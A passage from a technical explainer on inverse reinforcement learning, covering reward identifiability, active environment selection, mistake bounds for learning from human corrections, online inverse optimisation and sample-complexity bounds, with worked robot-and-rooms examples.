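$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

when θ₁ is 0. The zeros mean that a million demonstrations in these environments would reveal nothing about the workshop.

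The *identifiable subspace* of an environment contains the directions the environment provides information about. It provides no information about the other directions because of potential shaping and unreachable states. The subspace doesn't depend on θ, so a lab can compute it before anyone gives a demonstration, by simulating a robot that acts at random. The subspaces of all the available environments span a joint identifiable subspace of dimension $d_U$, which is 2 in the example and at most 1,000 in the running case.

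### The ellipsoid and the selection rule

After k rounds, the learner adds up the curvature matrices of the environments it has visited. The total, $\mathcal{H}_k$, describes how much it knows about each direction. If there is enough information in every identifiable direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true parameters lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate $\theta_k$:

$$(\theta_k-\theta)^\top\mathcal{H}_k\,(\theta_k-\theta)\;\le\;\beta_k^2\approx\frac{40\,d_\star}{m}\log\frac{3\eta d_\star km}{\delta}.$$

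Here m is the number of trajectories per round. The *effective dimension* $d_\star$ equals $d_U/\eta$ when the robot's moves always succeed, and can be larger when chance events in the environment add noise to the trajectories.

The ellipsoid is narrower in directions with more information. Suppose both rooms are worth 0 and the lab has visited each of the ten environments once. The total information is then 2.25 about the kitchen and 0.25 about the workshop, so the ellipsoid is three times as wide in the workshop direction as in the kitchen direction.

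A wide ellipsoid matters only if some environment is sensitive to errors in that direction. Villin and colleagues therefore compare what an environment would reveal with what the learner already knows, and call the largest ratio the *information gain*:

$$g_k(E)=\max_{v}\frac{v^\top\mathcal{H}_E\,v}{v^\top\mathcal{H}_k\,v}.$$

The regret in $E$ is provably at most $g_k(E)\,\beta_k^2$. The learned reward might therefore do worst in the environment with the largest gain $g_k(E)$. The learner also has the most left to learn there, so it chooses that environment next.

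In the example, the gain is 1/9 in each kitchen environment and 1 in the workshop environment. The learner visits the workshop until it has as many demonstrations there as in all nine kitchen environments combined, then divides its visits evenly between the two rooms. After 100 demonstrations, it has about 50 from each room, while a learner that rotates through the ten environments has 90 from the kitchen and 10 from the workshop.

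With N demonstrations about a room, the expected regret there is about 1/(2N). The active learner's regret is therefore about 0.01 in each room, and the rotating learner's is about 0.05 in the workshop. The rotating learner would need 500 demonstrations to match the active one. The factor of five between the learners is the number of environments (ten) divided by the number of directions (two).

### Why the error falls as 1/n

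The proof of the general result tracks the determinant of $\mathcal{H}_k$ within the identifiable subspace. This determinant grows as the ellipsoid's volume shrinks. Visiting an environment multiplies it by at least one plus that environment's information gain. But one round can provide only limited information, so over $n$ rounds the logarithm of the determinant grows by at most about $d_U \log n$. The average gain per round therefore can't be much more than $d_U \log(n)/n$.

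The learner always visits an environment whose gain is close to the largest, and an environment's gain never rises as information accumulates. So after n rounds no available environment can have a gain much above this average. Multiplying by $\beta^2$ gives Theorem 3.6: in every available environment,

$$\text{regret}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}\right).$$

The number of environments doesn't appear in this expression. For a learner that rotates through the environments, the same analysis guarantees only $d_\star|\mathcal{P}|/(nm)$, where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of environments. In the running case, with 10,000 environments and up to 1,000 directions, active selection improves the guarantee by a factor of at least ten. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so the actual advantage could be smaller or larger.

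Even the better rate requires many demonstrations when there are 1,000 unknown directions. With η = 20 and moves that always succeed, $d_\star$ is 50. Reaching a regret of 0.01 over a whole trajectory then takes five million demonstrations, or about 417,000 hours of operator time, ignoring constants and logarithms. This proof builds on Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis of a single fixed environment, where the error also falls as 1/n but without the extra factor of $d_U$.

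The bound depends on the total number of demonstrations, nm, as long as each batch contains at most $\eta d_\star H^2$ trajectories, where H is the number of steps per trajectory. With 1,000 directions and 20 steps, that limit is at least 400,000 trajectories. If rearranging environments is expensive, a lab can therefore collect larger batches in fewer rounds without weakening the rate.

### What the warm-up costs

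The selection rule depends on the curvature at the true parameters, which the learner doesn't know. If the kitchen is really worth 5 and the learner assumes 0, it overestimates the information from each kitchen demonstration by a factor of 38. It may then neglect the kitchen because it believes it has already learned enough.

Theorem 3.6 therefore begins with a warm-up, in which the learner rotates through the environments until it has enough information about even the least-informed direction. If $\lambda_k$ is the information in that direction after k rounds, the warm-up ends when

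$$\lambda_k\ge 2R^2\beta_n^2,\qquad R=\eta B_\phi H(H+1),$$

where $B_\phi$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. Because R is squared, the required amount of information grows with the fourth power of the horizon. Villin and colleagues prove that the warm-up takes at most

$$|\mathcal{P}|\left\lceil\frac{2R^2\beta_n^2}{\lambda_{|\mathcal{P}|}}\right\rceil$$

rounds, where $\lambda_{|\mathcal{P}|}$ is the information in the least-informed direction after one full sweep.

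The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, but the number of rounds needed to guarantee it does. In the running case, the warm-up bound is at least one sweep, or 10,000 rounds. The theorem also requires the warm-up to be no more than half of all rounds. A lab relying on this bound would therefore need at least 20,000 rounds before the 1/n guarantee applied, twice as many as it would take to demonstrate the task once in every environment. At one demonstration per round, that is 1,667 hours.

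The warm-up becomes long when informative environments are rare, not simply when there are many environments. If the lab adds a copy of every environment, $|\mathcal{P}|$ and $\lambda_{|\mathcal{P}|}$ both double, so their ratio stays the same. But adding 90 more kitchen environments to the original ten multiplies the warm-up bound by ten without providing any information about the workshop.

A lab can make the warm-up much shorter by rotating through fewer environments, because the proof holds however the learner meets the warm-up condition. The lab can use a simulator to find a set of environments that spans the joint identifiable subspace. The set needs at most $d_U$ environments, since each can be chosen to add at least one new direction. In the running case, a sweep would then take at most 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000. The active phase can still choose from all 10,000 environments.

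The least-informed direction is harder to deal with. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, worth 1 and 0. Actions have no effect in one environment, while in the other, one action in one state raises the chance of ending up in the worse state by a small amount β. The pair of environments passes the rank test for any positive β, but when β is small, the demonstrations also fit a reward with the opposite sign almost perfectly.

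With β = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, a demonstrator with η = 1 takes that action 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. Telling the two rewards apart with 95% confidence takes about 130,000 observations of that choice. If the lab guesses the wrong sign and then uses the reward in an environment where the robot can control its state, the robot will tend to leave the better state.

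The warm-up condition is out of reach for realistic problems even when every direction is equally well covered. One trajectory can provide at most $\eta H^2B_\phi^2$ units of information, summed over all directions, so the least-informed direction gets at most $1/d_U$ of that. Comparing this with the required level shows that the warm-up can't end before the lab has collected

$$nm\ge 80\,d_U^2\,(H+1)^2\log\frac{3\,d_U\,nm}{\delta}$$

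demonstrations. For 1,000 directions, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, that is more than a trillion. If moves always succeed, the proof works with a smaller R, but the minimum is still about ten billion.

Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is conservative but say that much shorter warm-ups worked well in their experiments. A learner can't compute the true length of the warm-up because it depends on the unknown parameters. They provide a version of the bound that a lab can compute in advance, but it contains a factor of $e^{RB_\theta}$, where $B_\theta$ is the maximum length of θ. In their experiments $B_\theta$ is 1 and R is 202,000, so the bound is far too large to use for planning the warm-up.

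The paper also analyses an offline version that uses the curvature at θ = 0 to pick all the environments before any demonstrations are observed. Its warm-up bound doesn't contain the number of environments, but does contain a factor of $e^{2RB_\theta}$.

### The experiments

The claim of "up to five times fewer demonstrations" comes from an experiment with 100 mazes. The mazes had 49 squares each and the same three goals, and walls blocked off every goal in about a third of them. The learner received one trajectory of 100 steps per round. Active selection reached the same worst-case regret after 20 demonstrations as rotation did after 100.

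This version had no warm-up, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The version with a warm-up used a third of its 100 rounds to rotate through the mazes, too few to visit each one once, and needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the active-only version.

In another experiment, on sets of ten randomly generated environments, the researchers varied the length of the warm-up. A longer warm-up always led to higher regret. Using a third of the rounds for warm-up raised the final regret by about 15%, and using all of them roughly tripled it.

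The experiments support the selection rule but don't test the theorem, because they stopped at 100 demonstrations. The warm-up condition would require almost 4,000, even with only one unknown direction and moves that always succeed. Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may not need a separate warm-up because it naturally starts with environments that cover new directions, but nobody has proved this yet.

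How much a lab gains from active selection depends on its environments. When all ten environments revealed the same information, every method did about equally well. When the environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, the active learner visited them about equally often, much as rotation would. Active selection helped most when some environments were much more unusual than others, as in the kitchen and workshop example.

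In the mazes, the active learner often chose layouts where the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, who write that unsolvable mazes provide no information and whose rule tends to avoid them. Under Villin and colleagues' model, however, a demonstrator with nothing to gain moves at random, so random movement is evidence that all the reachable squares are worth the same. A person who couldn't reach a goal would more likely stand still or complain than move at random. A lab working with people should probably exclude such environments, even if their calculated information gain is high.

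Computing time may also limit how many environments a lab can consider. Each active round requires an optimal policy for every available environment. In the running case, each round requires 10,000 policies and 10,000 information matrices. Each matrix has a million entries, and together they take up about 80 gigabytes. Villin and colleagues tested only small environments where they could compute policies exactly, and left larger ones to future work.

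### Environments outside the available set

A lab usually wants a reward that also works in environments it couldn't use for demonstrations. Theorem 3.7 covers any new environment E with the same states, actions and features:

$$\text{regret}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\right)+O\!\left(g_\perp(E)\,B_\theta^2\right).$$

The first term shrinks as the lab collects demonstrations, but the second is a bias that remains however many it collects. Here $g_\perp(E)$ is the largest curvature of the new environment in directions that none of the available environments provide information about.

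Suppose the lab has only the nine kitchen environments, and the workshop is really worth 1. An estimate of −1 fits the demonstrations as well as the true value does. With that estimate, a robot that later has access to the workshop enters it 27% of the time instead of 73%, and its regret is about 0.46. To avoid this, the lab would have to add an environment with a workshop or have some other reason to restrict the reward class.

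The bias is zero if the new environment depends only on directions that the available ones cover. Like the rank test, this can be checked in a simulator before any data is collected. If the check fails, the theorem guarantees little, because its notation hides a factor that can grow exponentially with R. In the experiments, keeping that factor moderate would require the new environment's identifiable subspace to be within about 1/400,000 radians of the joint subspace.

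In practice, transfer to new environments was much better than this suggests. After 100 demonstrations in ten environments, the researchers tested the learned rewards on 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the highest regret:

| Method | Trained on evenly varied environments | Trained on unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
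| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Rotation | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

When the environments varied evenly, almost all of the benefit came from using more than one, and little came from how they were chosen. With uneven variation, active selection reduced the highest regret by about a third compared with rotation, which is useful but more modest than the fivefold saving in the mazes.

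### Demonstrators who don't fit the model

In all of these experiments, simulated demonstrators followed the assumed noise model exactly, and the learner was given their temperature η, which a lab has to guess when the demonstrators are people.

Suppose the workshop is worth 1 and the lab assumes η = 1, but the operator is less consistent, with η = 0.5. The operator enters the workshop 62% of the time, while the lab's model predicts 73%. The lab attributes the difference to the reward and concludes that the workshop is worth only 0.5. In general, assuming the wrong η multiplies all the estimated rewards by the true η divided by the assumed one.

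This doesn't change which room the robot prefers. With enough demonstrations, the robot would reproduce the operator's behaviour in every available environment, including its inconsistency. The resulting regret in the example is 0.028, and Villin and colleagues' upper limit, which grows with the square of the relative error in η, is 0.049. However, the scale of the rewards is now wrong by a factor of two, which matters if engineers later add a known penalty, such as one for battery use.

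Villin and colleagues prove that their regret bounds still hold for such demonstrators, with an extra term for the demonstrator's own regret. The proof covers only very small errors, though, because it requires the distance between the true parameters and those that explain the demonstrator's behaviour to be at most 1/R. With 20 steps, η = 20, and features and parameters of length 1, R is 8,400, so the assumed temperature would have to be correct to within about 0.012%. The rule may well work with larger errors too.

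The proof also requires a single set of parameters to explain the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. An operator who is careful on a dry floor and clumsy on a slippery one violates this condition, because the same preference looks weaker on the slippery floor. Active selection could make the problem worse by sending the operator to unusual environments, where people are probably most likely to make mistakes. A lab can check for this by estimating the same preference in each of two environments that reveal it. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the operator's consistency probably depends on the environment, and more demonstrations won't correct the resulting error.

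## Learning from tasks that nobody selected

So far, the lab has chosen what the demonstrator sees. Once a robot is at work, its tasks come from customers and circumstances, and they may not be informative. Amin and colleagues also study this case. Their agent may never learn the reward, so they count its serious mistakes instead.

### The protocol

Each round goes as follows:

1. A task arrives with its known reward R. It may come from an adversary who knows the agent's method.
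2. The agent proposes a policy.
3. The person judges how much worse this policy is than the best one under θ + R, where θ is the reward the agent doesn't know.
4. If the loss is at most ε, the person does nothing. If it is larger, the round counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best policy.

The demonstration only has to reveal the policy's state occupancies, so the person needn't specify actions for states the robot would never reach.

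Since a policy's value is the dot product of its occupancies with θ + R, every task is a choice from a list of vectors, one per policy. If the agent picks x and the best vector is x\*, the loss is (θ + R)·(x\* − x). The bounds depend only on the number of parameters d, not on the length of the list, which is $5^{1000}$ for a robot with 1,000 states and five actions. They assume that every parameter is between −1 and 1 and that the absolute values in each vector sum to at most 1, as they always do for occupancies.

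### The ellipsoid algorithm

The agent keeps an ellipsoid that is certain to contain θ and acts as if its centre c were the true reward. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, the smallest ellipsoid that contains the cube of possible rewards. If the person doesn't object, the ellipsoid stays the same.

After a mistake, the agent knows two things. The person's choice beats its own by more than ε under the true reward, and its own choice looked at least as good under c:

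$$(\theta+R)^\top(x^*-x)>\epsilon,\qquad (c+R)^\top(x^*-x)\le 0.$$

Subtracting cancels the task reward and leaves

$$(\theta-c)^\top(x^*-x)>\epsilon.$$

So θ lies on a known side of a plane through c. The agent discards the other half of the ellipsoid and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half.

Suppose the agent's estimate is 0 for both the kitchen and the workshop, and a task adds a bonus of 0.2 in the kitchen. The robot goes to the kitchen, and the operator shows that it should have gone to the workshop. The agent then discards the reward functions that favour the kitchen over the workshop. With ε = 0.01, the correction shows that the workshop is worth at least 0.21 more than the kitchen, but the algorithm doesn't use this extra information.

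To bound the number of mistakes, Amin and colleagues compare how fast the ellipsoid shrinks against how small it can get. Each cut multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, a standard result from linear programming.

The shrinking has to stop because the agent never removes rewards close enough to the truth. If a cut removes some reward θ′, then (θ′ − c)·(x\* − x) is negative, and subtracting it from the inequality above gives (θ − θ′)·(x\* − x) > ε. The absolute values in x\* − x sum to at most 2, so θ′ must differ from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one parameter. Every reward within ε/2 of θ in all parameters therefore remains. Even if θ is at a corner of the original cube, these rewards fill a cube with sides of ε/2, which contains a ball of radius ε/4.

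The volume thus starts at that of a ball of radius √d and never falls below that of a ball of radius ε/4. The logarithm of the ratio is $d\ln(4\sqrt d/\epsilon)$, and each mistake uses up at least 1/(2(d+1)) of it. The number of mistakes M therefore satisfies

$$M\le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

At ε = 0.01, this is about 1,570 mistakes for ten parameters and 18.9 million for the 1,000 parameters of the running example. At five minutes each, correcting 18.9 million mistakes would take about 1.6 million hours.

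The proof doesn't rely on the demonstration being optimal, so the person can show any policy that beats the agent's by more than ε. Such a policy is often easier to find than the best one.

### How many mistakes are unavoidable

Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. The adversary tests one parameter at a time. In the rooms example, the robot starts in a reference room with reward 0 and can either stay there forever or move to room j forever. The adversary draws each room's reward at random between −1 and 1 and goes through all d rooms in turn. The robot has no information about a room before that room's turn, so it guesses wrong about half the time.

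The adversary then goes through the rooms again with new task rewards. If the agent now knows that a room is worth between 0 and 1, the adversary sets the task reward there to −0.5, so the total is equally likely to be positive or negative and the agent has to guess again. Each pass roughly halves the range of possible values, until it is about ε wide.

At ε = 0.01 there are six useful passes, and the chances of a mistake add up to about 2.6 per room. The running case therefore has a minimum of about 2,600 mistakes, compared with seven full policies when the lab chose the tasks. The difference is mainly because each of the adversary's tasks reveals only one choice.

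### Cutting through the centre of gravity

The 18.9 million figure is about 7,000 times larger than 2,600, and almost all of that factor comes from the ellipsoids. With 1,000 parameters, a new ellipsoid around half of the old one has up to 99.95% of the old volume, so the agent immediately adds back most of the volume it discarded.

Suppose the agent instead keeps the exact set of remaining rewards and acts on that set's centre of gravity. Grünbaum's theorem states that any plane through the centre of gravity of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or 37%, on each side. Every mistake then removes at least 37% of the volume. The set starts as a cube with sides of 2 and always contains a cube with sides of ε/2, so the same proof gives

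$$M\le\frac{d\ln(4/\epsilon)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-1/e}}\approx 2.2\,d\ln\frac{4}{\epsilon}.$$

This is about 130 mistakes for ten parameters and about 13,000 for 1,000 parameters, which would take roughly 1,090 hours to correct. The upper bound is now only five times the minimum.

*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses Grünbaum's theorem in the same way for a closely related problem, and derives its cuts from the same pair of inequalities. It also gives a version of the theorem for planes that pass near the centre of gravity instead of through it, so an approximate centre is good enough. This matters because computing the exact centre is impractical in 1,000 dimensions.

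Finding even an approximate centre of gravity takes a lot of computation. Jiang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization*, compare methods that search for a small target region using planes that separate each guess from the target. With $d$ parameters, finding the centre by random walks takes on the order of $d^7$ operations in total, ignoring logarithms, while their method takes $d^3$ and needs the same order of planes. For 1,000 parameters, that is on the order of $10^{21}$ operations compared with $10^9$. Their method suits this problem because an estimate within ε/2 of θ in every parameter never causes a mistake, so the set of such estimates can serve as the target region.

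If the parameters are weights on 1,000 features that can all be active at once, Amin and colleagues divide the feature totals by 1,000 to meet their assumptions. This scaling turns a loss of 0.01 into 0.00001, which raises the centre-of-gravity bound to about 28,000 mistakes and the ellipsoid bound to about 33 million.

### Total shortfall

A mistake bound ignores losses below ε, which can add up over many tasks. *Online inverse linear optimisation* instead bounds the sum of all the losses. After every task, the agent sees what the person chose, much as a navigation service records which route a driver took. The person never judges the agent.

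Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider formulated the problem in 2017 and gave a method whose total shortfall over T tasks grows as √T. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (*Contextual Inverse Optimization*, 2021) and Gollapudi and colleagues reduced the growth to log T, but their methods store every past answer as a constraint and slow down as T increases. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues avoided the slowdown in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025).

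Progress was very fast in the second half of 2026. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) proved a bound proportional to d that doesn't grow with T, but its method is far too slow to run with many parameters. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) then achieved a bound of the same order with a fast method. An AI system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro found that paper's main result from a single prompt. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) improved the dependence on d to √d, again with a slow method, and *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) achieved the √d bound with a fast one.

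The table leaves out constants and the computation needed to find the best action for an estimate. It applies when θ and all the options have length at most 1.

| Method | Total shortfall | Computing per task |
|---|---|---|
| Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel | d⁴ log T | polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | d log T | polynomial in d and T |
| Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues | d log T | d² plus a projection |
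| Dewasurendra | d | exponential in d |
| Cai and colleagues | d | d² |
| Sakaue | √d | exponential in d |
| Gupta and colleagues | √d | d² log T on average |
| Minimum for any method | √d | |

The method of Cai and colleagues keeps a single estimate p and never rules anything out. When the person's choice differs from the agent's, let v be the direction from the agent's choice to the person's, scaled to length 1. The agent moves p towards v, taking smaller steps in directions where it has already had many corrections. A matrix H, initially the identity, keeps track of those directions:

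$$s=\sqrt{v^\top H^{-1}v},\qquad H\leftarrow H+\frac{\tau}{s}\,vv^\top,\qquad p\leftarrow p+\alpha H^{-1}v.$$

Here α and τ are fixed constants. The proof shows that the total shortfall is finite if the sum of all the s² is finite. With one parameter, s² falls roughly as 1/t² after t corrections, so the sum is finite. Without the division by s in the update of H, s² would fall only as 1/t and the sum would grow as log T.

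Gupta and colleagues reduce the d in the bound to √d by removing a term from H once the estimate has moved far from where it was when the agent added that term. Their bound is less than 13√d, or about 400 for 1,000 parameters.

In the running case, however, each parameter can be as large as 1, so θ can have length √1000 and the bound becomes about 12,750. The loss on a single task is never more than 2, so the bound is uninformative for the first 6,000 tasks. After a million tasks, it limits the average loss to about 0.013. It also limits the number of mistakes of more than 0.01 to about 1.3 million, which is much weaker than the centre-of-gravity limit of 13,000. The mistake bound is therefore more useful to a lab whose main expense is corrections, while the bound on total loss may matter more to one that runs millions of cheap tasks.

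Dewasurendra's bound on the number of mistakes above a threshold holds for all thresholds at once. In the running example, at most about 9,000 mistakes have a loss above 0.01, and at most about 3,000 of these have a loss above 0.5. The agent doesn't need to be told about its mistakes to get this guarantee, but it would have to take a vote among more than $500^{1000}$ candidates.

More detailed feedback could lower the number of mistakes much further. Cai and colleagues show that if the agent learns the exact size of each mistake, it makes at most d of them, because each one then provides an equation instead of an inequality. In the running example, that would be at most 1,000 mistakes, though few people could say exactly how large a mistake was.

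Restricting the reward class also helps. Sakaue (2026) proves in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* that the total shortfall is at most of order log d if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For 1,000 parameters, this reduces a factor of 32 to 7, ignoring constants.

### Corrections from single trajectories

The ellipsoid algorithm needs the occupancies of a whole policy, but an operator normally sees and demonstrates only single runs. Amin and colleagues adapt the protocol in three ways.

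First, the operator judges actions instead of policies. A good policy can have an unlucky run, so one run isn't enough to show whether the policy is bad. The operator objects only if the robot takes an action that is more than ε worse than the best action in that state.

The operator also starts the demonstration from the state where the robot went wrong. If the robot mishandles a jammed door, a new run from the front entrance might never reach one.

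Finally, the agent collects a batch of mistakes before making a cut, because chance events make any single demonstration unreliable and their effect on the average falls as the batch grows. Getting the error in the average below a fraction of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations per batch, so the total number of mistakes is of order d²/ε², up to logarithms. In the running example, that is ten billion mistakes. Cutting through the centre of gravity would reduce the total to order d/ε², or ten million.

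If the robot's moves always succeed and the operator acts consistently, there is no noise to average out, so batches are unnecessary. The demonstrations still have to be long enough to include most of the discounted reward. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 71 steps.

### A fixed environment with adjustable task rewards

Some labs can't change the environment but can offer bonuses and penalties in it. Amin and colleagues show that such a lab can identify θ if the available policies differ enough from one another.

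They measure this with the *spread*. Put the occupancy vectors of K policies side by side as the columns of a matrix, subtract the average column from each, and take the d-th largest singular value. The spread is zero if all the policies agree in some direction, and then no task reward can reveal θ in that direction. If it is positive, some sequence of $O(d^2\log(d/\epsilon))$ tasks brings every parameter to within

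$$\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}}$$

of its true value. The lab sets the task reward to −c, so that every policy looks equally good to the agent. If c is far from θ, at least one of these policies is a costly mistake. The theorem assumes that the agent happens to pick a bad one, which it has no way of doing on purpose.

Suppose a robot can stay in the reference room, the kitchen or the workshop. The spread is 0.58, and the error is at most 1.7ε. If the robot can spend only 1% of its time in the workshop and has to spend the rest in the reference room, the spread falls to 0.007 and the bound rises to 141ε. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 1.4, so the lab learns almost nothing about the workshop, because misjudging it by 1 makes a difference of only 0.01, which isn't enough for the person to object.

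### Few mistakes do not mean the agent knows the reward

If the same task arrives every day, the agent makes at most one mistake, copies the demonstration from then on, and learns almost nothing else about θ. An agent can therefore go years without a mistake because its tasks are repetitive.

Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could cause another mistake, however the agent breaks ties, then its estimate of every parameter is within ε of the truth. If the estimate for some room were off by more than ε, an adversary could again set the task reward to −c and offer a choice between that room and the reference room, and the agent might pick the wrong one.

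But the lab can't observe whether some possible task would still cause a mistake, because it sees only the tasks that have arrived. The bound limits how many mistakes the agent makes, not when it makes them. An agent with a limit of 13,000 that has made 50 mistakes can still make 12,950 more, even after ten years without a mistake. The next mistake can also be as serious as the first.

Suppose one task in 10,000 involves a storeroom that the robot must not enter, and the robot does ten tasks a day. The storeroom comes up about once every 1,000 days, and there is a 48% chance that it doesn't come up in the first two years.

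If tasks arrive at random from a fixed distribution, then after 10,000 tasks in a row without a mistake, the lab can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 new tasks would cause one. This bound no longer holds once the robot moves to a new building or gets new customers.

The total shortfall can be bounded even if the number of suboptimal choices is infinite, since losses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 1. Sakaue notes that the √d bound doesn't rule this out. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves that the number is finite under stronger conditions: the options are vectors of whole numbers of limited size, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and each task has a single best option.

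### When the person misses an error

All the mistake bounds in Amin and colleagues' protocol assume that the person notices every loss above ε. They argue this is reasonable because the person only has to give a yes or no, and because an error the person doesn't recognise arguably shouldn't count as one. The second argument works for matters of taste but is much weaker when the harm is hidden or delayed, for example when a robot stores a solvent next to a heater and nothing happens until the winter.

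The ellipsoid algorithm updates only after a correction, so a missed error doesn't remove the true reward from the ellipsoid, and the bound on the number of corrections still holds. But the number of errors may exceed that bound. If the operator notices each error with probability one half, independently of the others, there could be about 26,000 errors on average for the 13,000 corrections. If the operator never notices a certain kind of error, the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

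Objecting too often is harmful only if the objections are wrong. If the operator corrects real losses smaller than ε, the agent still gets valid cuts, though the number of corrections may exceed the bound. But correcting a policy that was better than the operator's correction can make the agent discard the true reward, which the algorithm cannot recover.

The newer methods cope better with this because they never rule anything out. In the method of Cai and colleagues, wrong corrections add at most a constant multiple of their total error to the shortfall, if the lab knows an upper limit on that total in advance. The method in Sakaue's paper on small-loss regret doesn't need this limit. With d parameters, if the person's choices fall short of the best ones by D in total, the agent's shortfall relative to those choices is of order $\sqrt d+d^{1/4}\sqrt D$. For example, with 1,000 parameters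 and 10,000 choices that are each 0.01 worse than the best, D is 100, and the two terms are about 32 and 56.

The mistake bounds also leave out the time spent checking. The person has to judge every task, including those where the agent does well. At one minute per check, 100,000 tasks take 1,667 hours, more than the 1,090 hours for 13,000 corrections. A lab that wants to check less carefully should first find out what its operators miss, for instance by having the robot make known errors in a simulator and counting how many the operators catch.

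## Sampling demonstrations within a single environment

Some labs can't change their environment or add task rewards to it. They can only collect more data there, and no amount of it removes the ambiguity that a second environment would resolve. Such a lab can learn at most the feasible set. With finite data, it has to estimate the demonstrator's policy, and perhaps the transition probabilities, so its estimate of the feasible set will contain errors.

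### What an accurate feasible set costs

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how many samples it takes to keep these errors small. Their learner has a simulator it can set to any state, action and time step. Each sample returns one next state and one action by the demonstrator. Rewards are between −1 and 1 and can depend on the state, action and time step, up to a horizon of H steps. The estimated set of rewards is accurate to within ε if every reward in the estimated set has a counterpart in the true set that differs from it by at most ε in every entry, and vice versa.

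The feasible set has an explicit form. A reward is feasible exactly when it can be written as

$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{the demonstrator never takes } a \text{ in } s\},$$

where V is any function of the state and time step that is zero after the last step, and A is any non-negative penalty. This resembles the formula of Cao and colleagues for noisy demonstrators, with an unknown penalty in place of the logarithm of the action's probability.

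In this formula, V multiplies the transition probabilities, and V can be as large as H. Suppose a robot that pushes a jammed door gets through about half the time, and getting through is worth 1 per step for the remaining 20 steps. If the lab's estimate of the success rate is off by 0.01, the inferred reward for pushing is off by 0.2. To infer the reward to within 0.01, the lab needs to know the success rate to within 0.0005, and a standard error that small takes a million pushes.

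For S states and A actions, the lower bound on the number of samples is

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta}+S\Big)\right).$$

Its factors have different origins:

- H²/ε² comes from the problem with the door. The lab needs each probability to within about ε/H, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error.
- The third H appears because transition probabilities may change from step to step, so the lab has to learn H sets of them. If they stay the same, H² replaces H³.
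- SA counts the pairs of states and actions, each of which the lab has to sample separately.
- log(1/δ) comes from a problem where one unknown action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state, and the learner has to find out which.
- The S in the brackets comes from a problem where each action can lead to many next states with slightly unequal chances. There are exponentially many such patterns. The learner has to get the whole pattern right, because the guarantee covers every feasible reward, including the one that its errors distort most.

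For an environment with 1,000 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 4 × 10¹⁴ samples, ignoring the constant. It falls to 2 × 10¹³ if the transition probabilities don't change over time. Clever sampling can't help much in the worst case, because sampling every state, action and step equally often matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound for equal sampling, with all its constants, is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ samples.

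The whole sample requirement comes from learning the environment, because Metelli and colleagues prove the lower bound for a learner that already knows the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator is optimal, the lab needs to know which actions they ever take, but not how often. If the operator always takes the same action in a given state and time step, a lab with an exact simulator needs only one action label per state and time step, or 20,000 labels in this example.

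Restricting the reward class made identification easier in earlier sections, but here it can make it harder. Suppose a ramp leads to the kitchen 51% of the time and to the workshop otherwise, while the stairs lead to each half the time. If rewards depend only on the room, an operator who always takes the ramp must value the kitchen at least as much as the workshop. A lab that estimates the ramp's chance of leading to the kitchen at 49% will conclude the opposite. The difference between the ramp and the stairs can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed accuracy in the transition probabilities is enough. The same problem can arise if the reward must stay the same over time, or if the best action must be better than the others by a minimum margin. Metelli and colleagues add that this is a limitation of estimating the feasible set through the transition probabilities. It doesn't prove that state rewards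 are unlearnable, but their upper bound gives no guarantee for the running case if its 1,000 parameters are state rewards.

The lab must also choose one reward from the set, which always contains the reward that is zero everywhere. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares rule to pick one reward from all those that fit a noisy demonstrator. The rule gives a unique answer, but the choice is a convention, because the other rewards fit the demonstrations equally well.

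### Exploring without a simulator

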